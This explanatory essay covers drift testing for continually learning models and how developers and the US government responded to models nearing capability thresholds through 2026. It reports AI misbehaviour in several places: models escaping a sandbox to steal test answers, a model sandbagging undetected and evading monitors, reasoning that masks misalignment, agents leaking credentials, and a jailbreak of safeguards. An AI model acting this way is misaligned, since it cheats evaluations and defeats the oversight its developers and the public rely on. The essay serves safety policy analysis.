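Customers and outside evaluators usually can't see a model's weights, so they have to infer from its answers whether it has changed. This is difficult because the answers vary each time even when the model hasn't changed. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (October 2026), Kaplan set out to measure how small a change a test based on answers alone can detect.

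Kaplan wrote 30 questions about whether a model would seek more resources or access than its task needs, and 30 about whether it would accept being stopped or modified, each in six wordings. A third set had 35 harmful requests from a standard benchmark. Another AI model judged whether each reply was acceptable. Kaplan then fine-tuned two open models on 6,000 medical questions, varying the share of subtly harmful answers from none to all. Kaplan mainly compared each model with a copy trained only on correct answers, to separate the effect of the harmful content from the effect of training itself.

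Kaplan measured the false alarm rate by putting every question to each version twice and comparing the two sets of answers. The method wrongly indicated a change in 3 of 120 comparisons, which is about what chance would produce. Kaplan defines the smallest detectable drift as one that the test detects 80% of the time. For questions about self-interest, the smallest detectable drift was about 3 percentage points in the steadiest case and 6.5 to 11 in the others. For harmful requests, it was 11 to 23 points. A test with that many questions would probably miss CodeBot's six-point loss over a month. Halving the smallest detectable drift takes four times as many questions.

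The most surprising result came from a Qwen model that can reason in writing before it answers. The table shows how much its share of acceptable answers about self-interest changed, in percentage points.

| Harmful share of training | Reasoning on | Reasoning off |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 | −4.7 |
| 50% | −0.9 | −15.0 |
| 75% | −1.2 | −30.4 |
| 90% | −8.7 | −36.1 |
| 100% | −12.1 | −42.9 |

At 75%, the model passed with its reasoning on and failed badly with it off, although the weights were identical. About 256 tokens of reasoning were enough to mask most of the change. The reasoning looked as acceptable as the answers, so the model doesn't appear to have been hiding bad intentions. Companies often shorten or switch off reasoning to save money, so a test in the default setting may not cover the model that customers use.

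Kaplan tested only two small models and two subjects, medical and financial advice. The study doesn't cover closed models, updates by their developers, or a model that hides a change on purpose. It gives error rates for a measuring method but doesn't estimate how often drift happens.

### Evidence from systems in use

There is much less evidence about learning in real use. The clearest case of a commercial model learning bad behaviour this way is Cursor's Composer, which learned to issue broken commands and postpone edits. Kaplan also cites a study in which Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, and found that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. This shows that a product can change while keeping the same name, but the change may have come from an ordinary update by OpenAI rather than from learning from users.

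*Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) describes such silent updates as a problem for any business that builds on someone else's model. It recommends that the business write down how the model is allowed to behave, test the areas where a failure would matter most, and block any update that fails. In the paper's trials, these focused tests found faults that did not show up in overall scores.

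Other experiments study agents whose weights stay fixed while their notes and skills accumulate. *SEABench* (2026) compares agents that update themselves this way with otherwise matching agents that don't. In one case, the self-updating agent disclosed access information that nobody needed, while its counterpart kept it private. *Agent Drift* (2026) likewise attributes some drift to the growing context, since it happens without retraining.

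The harm may also appear long after its cause. In *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, Chu (2026) points out that a document planted by an attacker can corrupt an agent's memory and affect an unrelated session weeks later, and that some threats involve no distinct attack. Chu found no benchmark for threats that build up across sessions.

*The Devil Behind Moltbook* (2026) argues that safety must decay in a closed society of agents that learn only from one another. In its logs, some agents came to accept a dangerous plan by calling it "academic exploration". *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a survey published in October, treats this argument as a warning to designers rather than a general law, because the argument depends on formal assumptions, including complete isolation. The survey concludes that existing studies don't establish how common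 drift is when nobody is attacking the system. To find out, researchers would have to give agents only harmless experience, repeat the same safety questions throughout, and record which lessons each agent kept or rejected.

Deliberate fine-tuning can weaken safety in small models, and notes alone can sometimes weaken it too. No one yet knows whether a leading model would drift dangerously over months of ordinary work.

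### What triggers a new assessment now

Anthropic's 2024 policy had the most precise trigger. It called for a full assessment after a fourfold increase in "effective compute", which counts better algorithms as well as raw compute, or after six months of accumulated improvements. The compute threshold would rarely trigger an assessment of a model that learned in small steps. The 150-billion-weight model used earlier to illustrate Cursor's schedule would need 6,000 rounds of updates to quadruple its raw training compute. At five hours a round, that would take about 3.4 years, so the six-month limit would apply long before then.

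The current policy includes neither figure. Anthropic now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, covering its models as of a date no more than 30 days before publication. It also promises a separate analysis when it releases a model "significantly more capable" than any whose risks it has already analysed publicly. For a model used only inside the company, it allows itself 30 days for this analysis after deciding that the risks of misalignment or automated research are significantly greater.

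Anthropic's policy has the strength of comparing a model with those already analysed, because many small gains can add up to a significant one. A rule that compared each version only with the previous version would never apply to CodeBot. But Anthropic decides what is significant, and the policy leaves unclear whether a model that has learned for a month counts as a new model. OpenAI's practice of testing at each major release raises the same question, since a model that improves every night may have no major releases.

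The European rules fit continual learning better. Later updates by the same developer count as part of the same model, so the developer's duties continue. The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), which covers general-purpose AI (GPAI), calls model evaluations "integral along the entire model lifecycle" and says developers should keep checking whether their safeguards work. Developers that sign the code must update their report on a model when they have reason to think the report's justification no longer holds, for example because further training has materially changed the model's abilities. They must also update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a sample framework based largely on the code, has sections on monitoring after release and on updating reports.

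These rules still depend on the developer noticing a material change. Six months is also a long time for a system that updates daily, and CodeBot would have crossed its threshold in the first three weeks.

### Inspections, triggers, limits and staged release

In an August essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel suggests that if governments want to evaluate developers, monthly or quarterly risk inspections would make more sense than testing before release. Inspectors could use much the same tests as today, and fixed dates would prevent arguments about whether a change is big enough to require new tests. But inspectors would reach CodeBot ten days after it crossed the threshold if they came monthly, and about 70 days after if they came quarterly. Testing also takes time, so the results would describe a model that had already changed again. The schedule works only if the model changes slowly compared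 with the interval between inspections, and someone has to measure how fast it changes.

A developer could instead start a new assessment whenever it measures enough change. *RADE* (2026) proposes a simple statistic for this:

$$D = \Pr\left[g_t(x) \neq g_{t+1}(x)\right]$$

Here $x$ is a request, and $g_t(x)$ is what version $t$ does with it, such as answering, refusing or passing it to a person. $D$ is the share of requests that the next version treats differently. If it treats 12 of 1,000 test requests differently, $D$ is 1.2%, and staff examine those 12. $D$ can't detect a more dangerous answer to a question that both versions answer, so *RADE* pairs it with checks on content. It also recommends testing every update on both a fixed set of requests and a fresh one. To catch slow drift like CodeBot's, the developer should also compare each version with the one it released.

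Frequent testing has drawbacks too. A daily test with a 5% false alarm rate would raise at least one false alarm in about 79% of months, if the errors were independent. A developer that got used to false alarms might ignore a real one. Chan also warns that a model may adapt to repeated tests, especially if its answers are added to the data it learns from. Testers would then have to keep the tests out of that data and replace them regularly.

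Tests must also include everything that shapes the model's behaviour. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) recommends evaluating each accepted update together with the memory and tools that users will get. It also recommends not relying on the scores that led the developer to choose the update.

Limits on learning, such as Bach and colleagues' selection of examples, are meant to prevent the change. Oxford AIGI suggests separating the parts of a model that hold its safety behaviour from the parts that learn, though nobody yet knows how to do this reliably. *In-Cell Learning* offers a mathematical guarantee that a model can learn without changing the file its developer released. That helps with records tied to the file, but the model can still behave differently after learning, so the old test results don't automatically carry over.

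Limits on merging may be easier to apply. A developer could merge each copy's lessons only after they pass a test, and keep earlier versions of the model to restore. Lessons stored in notes are the easiest to control because staff can read and delete them. Oxford AIGI compares removing a bad lesson from the weights to brain surgery. Waiting for tests gives up some of the speed that makes merging attractive, and a developer whose rival merges every night would feel pressure to do the same.

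Staged release gives each update to a few users before everyone else. It catches faults that ordinary users notice, such as Composer's broken commands, but works poorly for a new ability to design weapons, which few honest users would discover. Anthropic has used a different kind of delay, pausing the general release of new advanced models in November so that safety and security could keep up, as Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Such a pause gives developers more time before release but doesn't deal with what a model learns afterwards.

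Pacchiardi and colleagues propose that, before release, developers run copies of a system through many simulated histories, some harmless and some hostile, to see what it could become. This would give developers some evidence about how quickly the system changes as well as how it behaves at the start. Pacchiardi and colleagues admit that small differences in experience may lead to very different results, which would make prediction hard.

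Chan suggests classifiers that check a model's inputs and outputs while people use it. Pacchiardi and colleagues object that developers tune such monitors to the released version, so they may miss new kinds of failure. The objection is strongest for monitors that read the model's reasoning, and weaker for a filter that detects instructions for making a pathogen, because the filter depends less on which version of the model wrote them.

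Oxford AIGI hopes that researchers will eventually check after every update whether the internal mechanisms behind a model's refusals are still there. Kaplan's results suggest caution in interpreting such checks. Training on correct medical advice moved an internal reading for power-seeking about twice as far as the harmful content added afterwards did, but it did not make the model's behaviour worse. A developer that relied on that reading alone would have stopped a harmless update.

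### Whether to write rules before such systems are common

Patel thinks it would be unwise to settle on a regulatory regime now. Most proposals assume that a company trains a model, checks it and then releases it, but he expects the distinction between training and release to disappear. Nobody knows what the technology will look like in a year, so a law written today could entrench an outdated approach and even do harm.

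In January, Oxford AIGI expected continual learning in leading models to be some way off and wanted to use the time to develop the missing tests, logs and definitions. But *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* argues that learning by updating weights may be closer than people assume, and Cursor already does a narrow form of it. Pacchiardi and colleagues would start with today's memory features, so that developers can make later systems easier to test. NIST, the US standards agency, has published a mathematical proof that it says supports continuous monitoring and updating for AI security (2026).

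Patel's argument is a good reason not to make a single pre-release test the legal requirement, but a weaker reason to delay other rules. The law could require developers to keep old versions, record what a model learned and when, and let inspectors compare the current model with the released one. These rules would be useful whether models learn through notes, weights or a method not yet invented. The inspections he proposes would need such records, and developers can't recreate them after the fact. But no one has the data to say how much drift should trigger a new assessment, so any figure fixed in law now would be a guess.

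## Whether crossing a threshold has changed what developers and governments do

A company that sets a capability threshold decides how it will respond to a dangerous model before it has a product to sell or a rival to catch up with. Since May 2025, several models have come close enough to a threshold to test whether companies keep to those decisions. The US government has also begun to restrict models, though not based on any published threshold. The table lists the main cases up to December 2026.

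| Case | Reason for acting | What stopped, and for how long |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Anthropic could not rule out its biological threshold | Nothing |
| ChatGPT Agent, July 2025 | OpenAI applied its High level for biology as a precaution | Nothing |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 | An order from the US Commerce Department | All public access, for 19 days |
| OpenAI's training, from July 2026 | The Hugging Face incident | Some advanced training, for two weeks; the largest run, until August 28 |
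| GPT-6 Astra, August 2026 | OpenAI could not rule out its Critical level for cyberattacks | Internal work that fell short of new security rules, until it met them |
| Anthropic's next model, November 2026 | A higher standard of safety, according to the company | Pre-training, for at least six weeks |

### Safeguards as a precaution

Anthropic's policy in May 2025 required stronger safeguards if a model had reached a threshold or if the company had not yet shown that the model was far enough below it. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections* explains that the company released Claude Opus 4 with these safeguards, known as AI Safety Level 3, although it had not determined whether the model needed them.

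Besides the classifiers that block dangerous biological material, Anthropic used more than 100 security controls to stop anyone from stealing the model's weights. Two people had to approve access to the weights, and Anthropic began to limit how fast data could leave the computers that store them. The limit works because the weights are so large. At a hypothetical limit of one megabyte a second, copying a 400-gigabyte model would take more than four and a half days, and staff might notice in that time.

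Anthropic later counted this episode as one of its policy's successes, because the company had to develop better classifiers to comply. But the eleven-month gap in filtering contractors' chats began in the same month as the safeguards. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, an essay from the time, accused the company of retreating from earlier promises as the new protections began.

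OpenAI reached a similar point two months later with ChatGPT Agent, a product that can browse the web and carry out tasks. OpenAI's framework required misuse safeguards before the release of any model rated High for biology. The company's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) says it had no "definitive evidence" that the product could help a novice cause severe biological harm, but applied the rating and safeguards as a precaution. Fortune's *OpenAI ChatGPT Agent could aid dangerous bioweapon development* (2025) confirms that this was OpenAI's first High rating for biology.

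*OpenAI hits the biorisk alarm with Agent*, from Transformer, reports that ChatGPT Agent answered four of ten questions correctly on one difficult biology test, compared with 1.5 for the earlier o3 model, but did about as well as o3 on several others. An outside review, *ChatGPT Agent evals and safeguards*, also found the two similar on OpenAI's tests of dangerous abilities. OpenAI rated Agent High but had not rated o3 High, so the difference in ratings came largely from judgement.

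The High rating soon became routine. OpenAI's 2026 *GPT-5.6 August update* treats both models in a general ChatGPT update as High for biology and cybersecurity. OpenAI uses the High level to decide which safeguards models need, not to keep them off the market.

OpenAI gave its first High rating for cybersecurity to GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, which led to a dispute about one of those safeguards. Critics said that OpenAI had skipped the required protection against the model's own misbehaviour in large-scale internal use. OpenAI replied that the rule applied only to models that could also work alone for long periods, and that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown this ability. Both sides accepted the rating, so a more precise threshold would not have settled the dispute.

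### Whether the Hugging Face models were already Critical

In July 2026, two OpenAI models escaped from a closed test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to steal the answers to the cybersecurity test they were taking. One was the newly released GPT-5.6 Sol, and the other was a more capable, unreleased model.

OpenAI's framework requires the company to halt development of a model at the Critical level until it has specified adequate safeguards. *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has …* (Nolan, 2026) quotes several people who thought OpenAI's models had reached that level. Nathan Calvin, of the campaign group Encode, said the unreleased model appeared to meet the definition and asked whether OpenAI disputed this. Tyler Johnson, of the watchdog group the Midas Project, thought that on a plain reading the models had crossed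 the threshold.

Johnson also saw how OpenAI could disagree. The first half of the definition requires a model to exploit flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-defended systems. The attack may not have involved the most serious kind of flaw, such as one that gives control of an operating system's core. The second half, which covers new attack strategies based on only a broad goal, fits the incident better, but people could still argue about whether the strategy was new and how well defended the targets were.

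OpenAI did not answer Nolan's question about the rating. On August 7, it stated that it had assessed Sol as High, and in September it described Astra as the first model it had designated Critical. This means that it had not designated either of the July models Critical, but OpenAI did not explain why in either announcement. The rating matters legally as well as for OpenAI's reputation, because California requires large developers to comply with their own frameworks.

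OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company immediately paused research runs in which its advanced models could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet, then decided case by case which could resume. OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release, and delayed its largest planned run for longer. In *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, Forlini (2026) calls this the first time OpenAI had paused any development over safety concerns.

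OpenAI also introduced a faster trigger, based on what a model does. Monitoring software should alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting suspicious activity. If the software finds that a model has probably broken through a critical security boundary, staff have another 30 minutes to show that the alarm is false. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity. The monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as running the models it monitors. A rule like this could catch a misbehaving model that no one had rated Critical, if the software detects the behaviour.

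### Astra's 27 days

On August 6, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out that Astra, which had no part in the Hugging Face incident, had reached the Critical level. It said so publicly the next day. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter rules on isolation, network access and protection of the weights, and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI also voluntarily told the White House about the delay.

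On August 18, many of the Astra workloads were still on hold, and OpenAI was moving safety research to the new environments first. It restarted its largest training run on August 28, declared Astra Critical on September 1, and released it on September 3, 27 days after the first warning. OpenAI had decided that the safeguards were good enough for release before it was sure that the model had crossed the threshold.

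Whether this satisfied the framework depends on how strictly one reads it. The framework calls for a halt only until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards, which it could do before building them. OpenAI listed new controls on the day it announced its concern, but was still defining some of the requirements over the following weeks, while smaller training runs continued. On a strict reading, all development should have stopped until it had finished. OpenAI could reply that the halt applies to models that have reached the Critical level, and that in August it did not yet know whether Astra had.

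Crossing the threshold changed the product. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a test of attempts to trick it into giving forbidden cyber help, compared with 59% for Sol. Classifiers also check requests, adding to the refusals the model learned in training. Initially, only a small group of testers had access to Astra for advanced cybersecurity work.

Monitoring, one of the three protections on which OpenAI based the release (along with the model's training and security), also got weaker. OpenAI acknowledges in its *Safety overview* (2026) that Astra is harder to monitor than Sol because its written reasoning is less likely to reveal incriminating information. When testers told Astra to do badly on purpose, it could do so undetected. OpenAI points out that most of this evidence comes from tests in which staff asked the model to evade the monitors, and that Astra broke safety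 rules less often than Sol overall.

In Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Anthropic said its own safeguards prevented behaviour that might require such a pause. Two weeks later, Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic had temporarily slowed down as well. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, called the slowdown a good first step but wanted predictable rules that outsiders could verify, instead of each company deciding as it goes along.

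### Anthropic's move away from acting alone

Anthropic had given up its pause commitment in February, before any model had triggered it. It had described its earlier policy as a promise not to train or release models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Version 3.0 of the policy removed that language and listed most of the demanding measures as recommendations for the whole industry.

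Anthropic said that only part of its original plan had worked. The policy had pushed its staff to build safeguards, and other companies had adopted similar frameworks. But Anthropic had also expected that reaching a threshold would persuade governments and rivals to act together, which had not happened. Some of the protections for more advanced models may be impossible for one company to put in place alone. Anthropic cites a report by the research organisation RAND, which concludes that security against the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

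The main argument is that developers face a collective action problem, in which stopping together would be best for everyone but stopping alone could make a catastrophe more likely. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a careful developer and a careless one are both building advanced AI, and the yearly chance of a catastrophe is 4%. If both stopped, the chance would fall to 1%. Anthropic fears that if only the careful developer stopped, the chance would rise to, say, 5%, because the careless one would take the lead and the careful one could no longer do useful safety research on the best models.

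The conclusion depends on the 5%. If having one fewer developer reduced the danger, or if the pause persuaded others to follow, the figure might be 3%, and the careful company should stop. GovAI argues that a pause would have been a believable sign that Anthropic took the risks seriously and might have prompted others to act. Nobody knows which figure is closer to the truth. Other developers face the same problem. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) quotes OpenAI staff who also want to slow down together.

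In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz accuses Anthropic of breaking promises on which people had based important decisions. He objects that nothing in the new policy can block a release. For its most serious thresholds, Anthropic recommends that developers make a "strong argument" that a model is safe. But each company judges its own argument, and a company that badly wants to release a model can always convince itself. He also worries that Anthropic will lose the practical ability to stop, because it no longer has to prepare for a pause.

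Anthropic's defenders can point to a footnote that allowed exceptions to its pledge. The first policy let the company relax its restrictions in an extreme emergency, and the second extended this to any case where a rival was about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards. GovAI notes that the pledge was therefore always conditional, but that Anthropic let people believe it was binding. GovAI's reviewers had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and on balance they preferred an honest statement to a promise the company wouldn't keep.

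The critics have the stronger argument, even given the footnote, because the change reversed the default. Anthropic used to start with strict safeguards and need a reason to lower them, but now it starts with weaker ones and raises them if rivals do or if it has a clear lead. In return, it gives outsiders regular risk reports, including on models it uses only internally. If the case for going ahead depends heavily on Anthropic adding little to the risk other developers already create, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must also approve the report.

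Other companies have moved in the same direction. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) finds that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally. Its panel of seven experts graded each company's safety framework, giving Anthropic a B−, OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C, Meta a C− and the other five companies a D or lower. Anthropic got the highest grade even after making the change that the panel wanted it to reverse. The evidence ends on June 3, so the grades don't reflect how OpenAI handled Astra.

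### The US order to withdraw two models

Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) notes that President Trump's order on voluntary cyber testing, signed on June 2, 2026, explicitly barred mandatory licensing. Ten days later, the Commerce Department used export-control law to stop foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) reports that the department gave the company 90 minutes.

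Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone that evening. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* traces the order to reports that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and made it perform cybersecurity tasks it was supposed to refuse. Anthropic replied that other available models could do the same tasks, and more than a hundred cybersecurity leaders agreed. An anonymous White House official said the government had first begged the company for hours to cooperate.

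The department published no capability threshold that the models had exceeded. In June, the legal publication Lawfare noted reports that the government had no plans to restrict other models with comparable cyber skills. It also described one view that the order was an overreaction at best and, at worst, another step in a campaign to punish Anthropic, which was fighting the Pentagon over military uses of its models. The government may have had a reasonable concern about a broken safeguard, but a capability threshold would have applied to every company whose models reached it.

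Two weeks after the order, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed a list of trusted partners to use Mythos 5 again, as Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* describes. Both models returned on July 1, according to an October analysis in Lawfare, which calls the result a licensing system in practice. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* and Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) make the same argument. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports a second case, in which OpenAI, under government pressure, first released GPT-5.6 only to users the government had vetted.

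The order also had a side effect that could make safeguards harder to enforce. The next day, the Chinese company Z.ai released a downloadable model and advertised it as free of such restrictions, according to a July article in Lawfare. Once people have copied such a model, its developer can't switch it off as it could if the model ran only on its own servers.

### A delay with no threshold behind it

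On November 30, Anthropic's chief executive announced that the company had postponed pre-training its next model from November to January. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) explains that Anthropic wanted better alignment and stronger protection of the weights before it began. No incident prompted the delay, and Amodei did not say that any model had crossed a threshold. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (ABC News, 2026) adds that Anthropic will extend the delay if safety work isn't far enough along by January.

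The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that the six-week delay will postpone dangerous abilities by a median of only two or three days (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low. The delay probably has so little effect because other research continues, and the run can use whatever researchers discover before it starts. Six weeks is still a long time for companies that are often only a few months apart.

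Amodei also promised that Anthropic will experiment with waiting 14 days before using each new leading model to improve the abilities of later ones. Lifland's group estimates that if Anthropic kept this up throughout a period of rapid automation, it would delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all office work by about four. The effect is much larger than that of the six-week delay because the wait slows the feedback loop with each new model. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) still considers 14 days hopelessly inadequate.

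Amodei rejects a complete pause as infeasible and undesirable. He wants the government to be able to block models that reach certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. Anthropic promised something close to this in its first policy, but a law would also bind its rivals.

### Separating thresholds from other causes

In these cases, thresholds mainly led companies to add safeguards within their means and to disclose what they had found. It is less clear that thresholds caused the halts. OpenAI paused much of its training because of an incident, and the government forced the only complete withdrawal. Anthropic's policy has no cyber threshold, yet the company kept its strongest cyber model from the general public for months, until it had a version with more safeguards.

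Astra is the best evidence that a threshold can slow development, but OpenAI found Astra's cyber skills within weeks of the Hugging Face incident, so it might have tightened its security just as much without a framework. The framework may instead have mattered more than the timing suggests, because it gave OpenAI a reason to test for the Critical level and a public commitment to meet. One case isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

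The public also sees only the threshold crossings that companies declare. According to GovAI, Anthropic admitted that the burdensome consequences of declaring that a model had reached a threshold gave it a reason not to do so. If other companies felt the same pressure, the known cases may be mostly those in which the response was easy enough to accept.

Nor does the absence of a catastrophe since May 2025 show that the safeguards worked. If the chance of one without them had been 5% a year, there would still have been about a 92% chance of getting through those 19 months safely:

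$$0.95^{19/12} \approx 0.92$$

The models in these cases all had fixed weights, so the company could hold back a version while it worked on safeguards. A model that learned from its users would already be in use when it crossed a threshold, and the developer would have to restrict or withdraw it while customers relied on it. Anthropic did this in June, but only under a government order.
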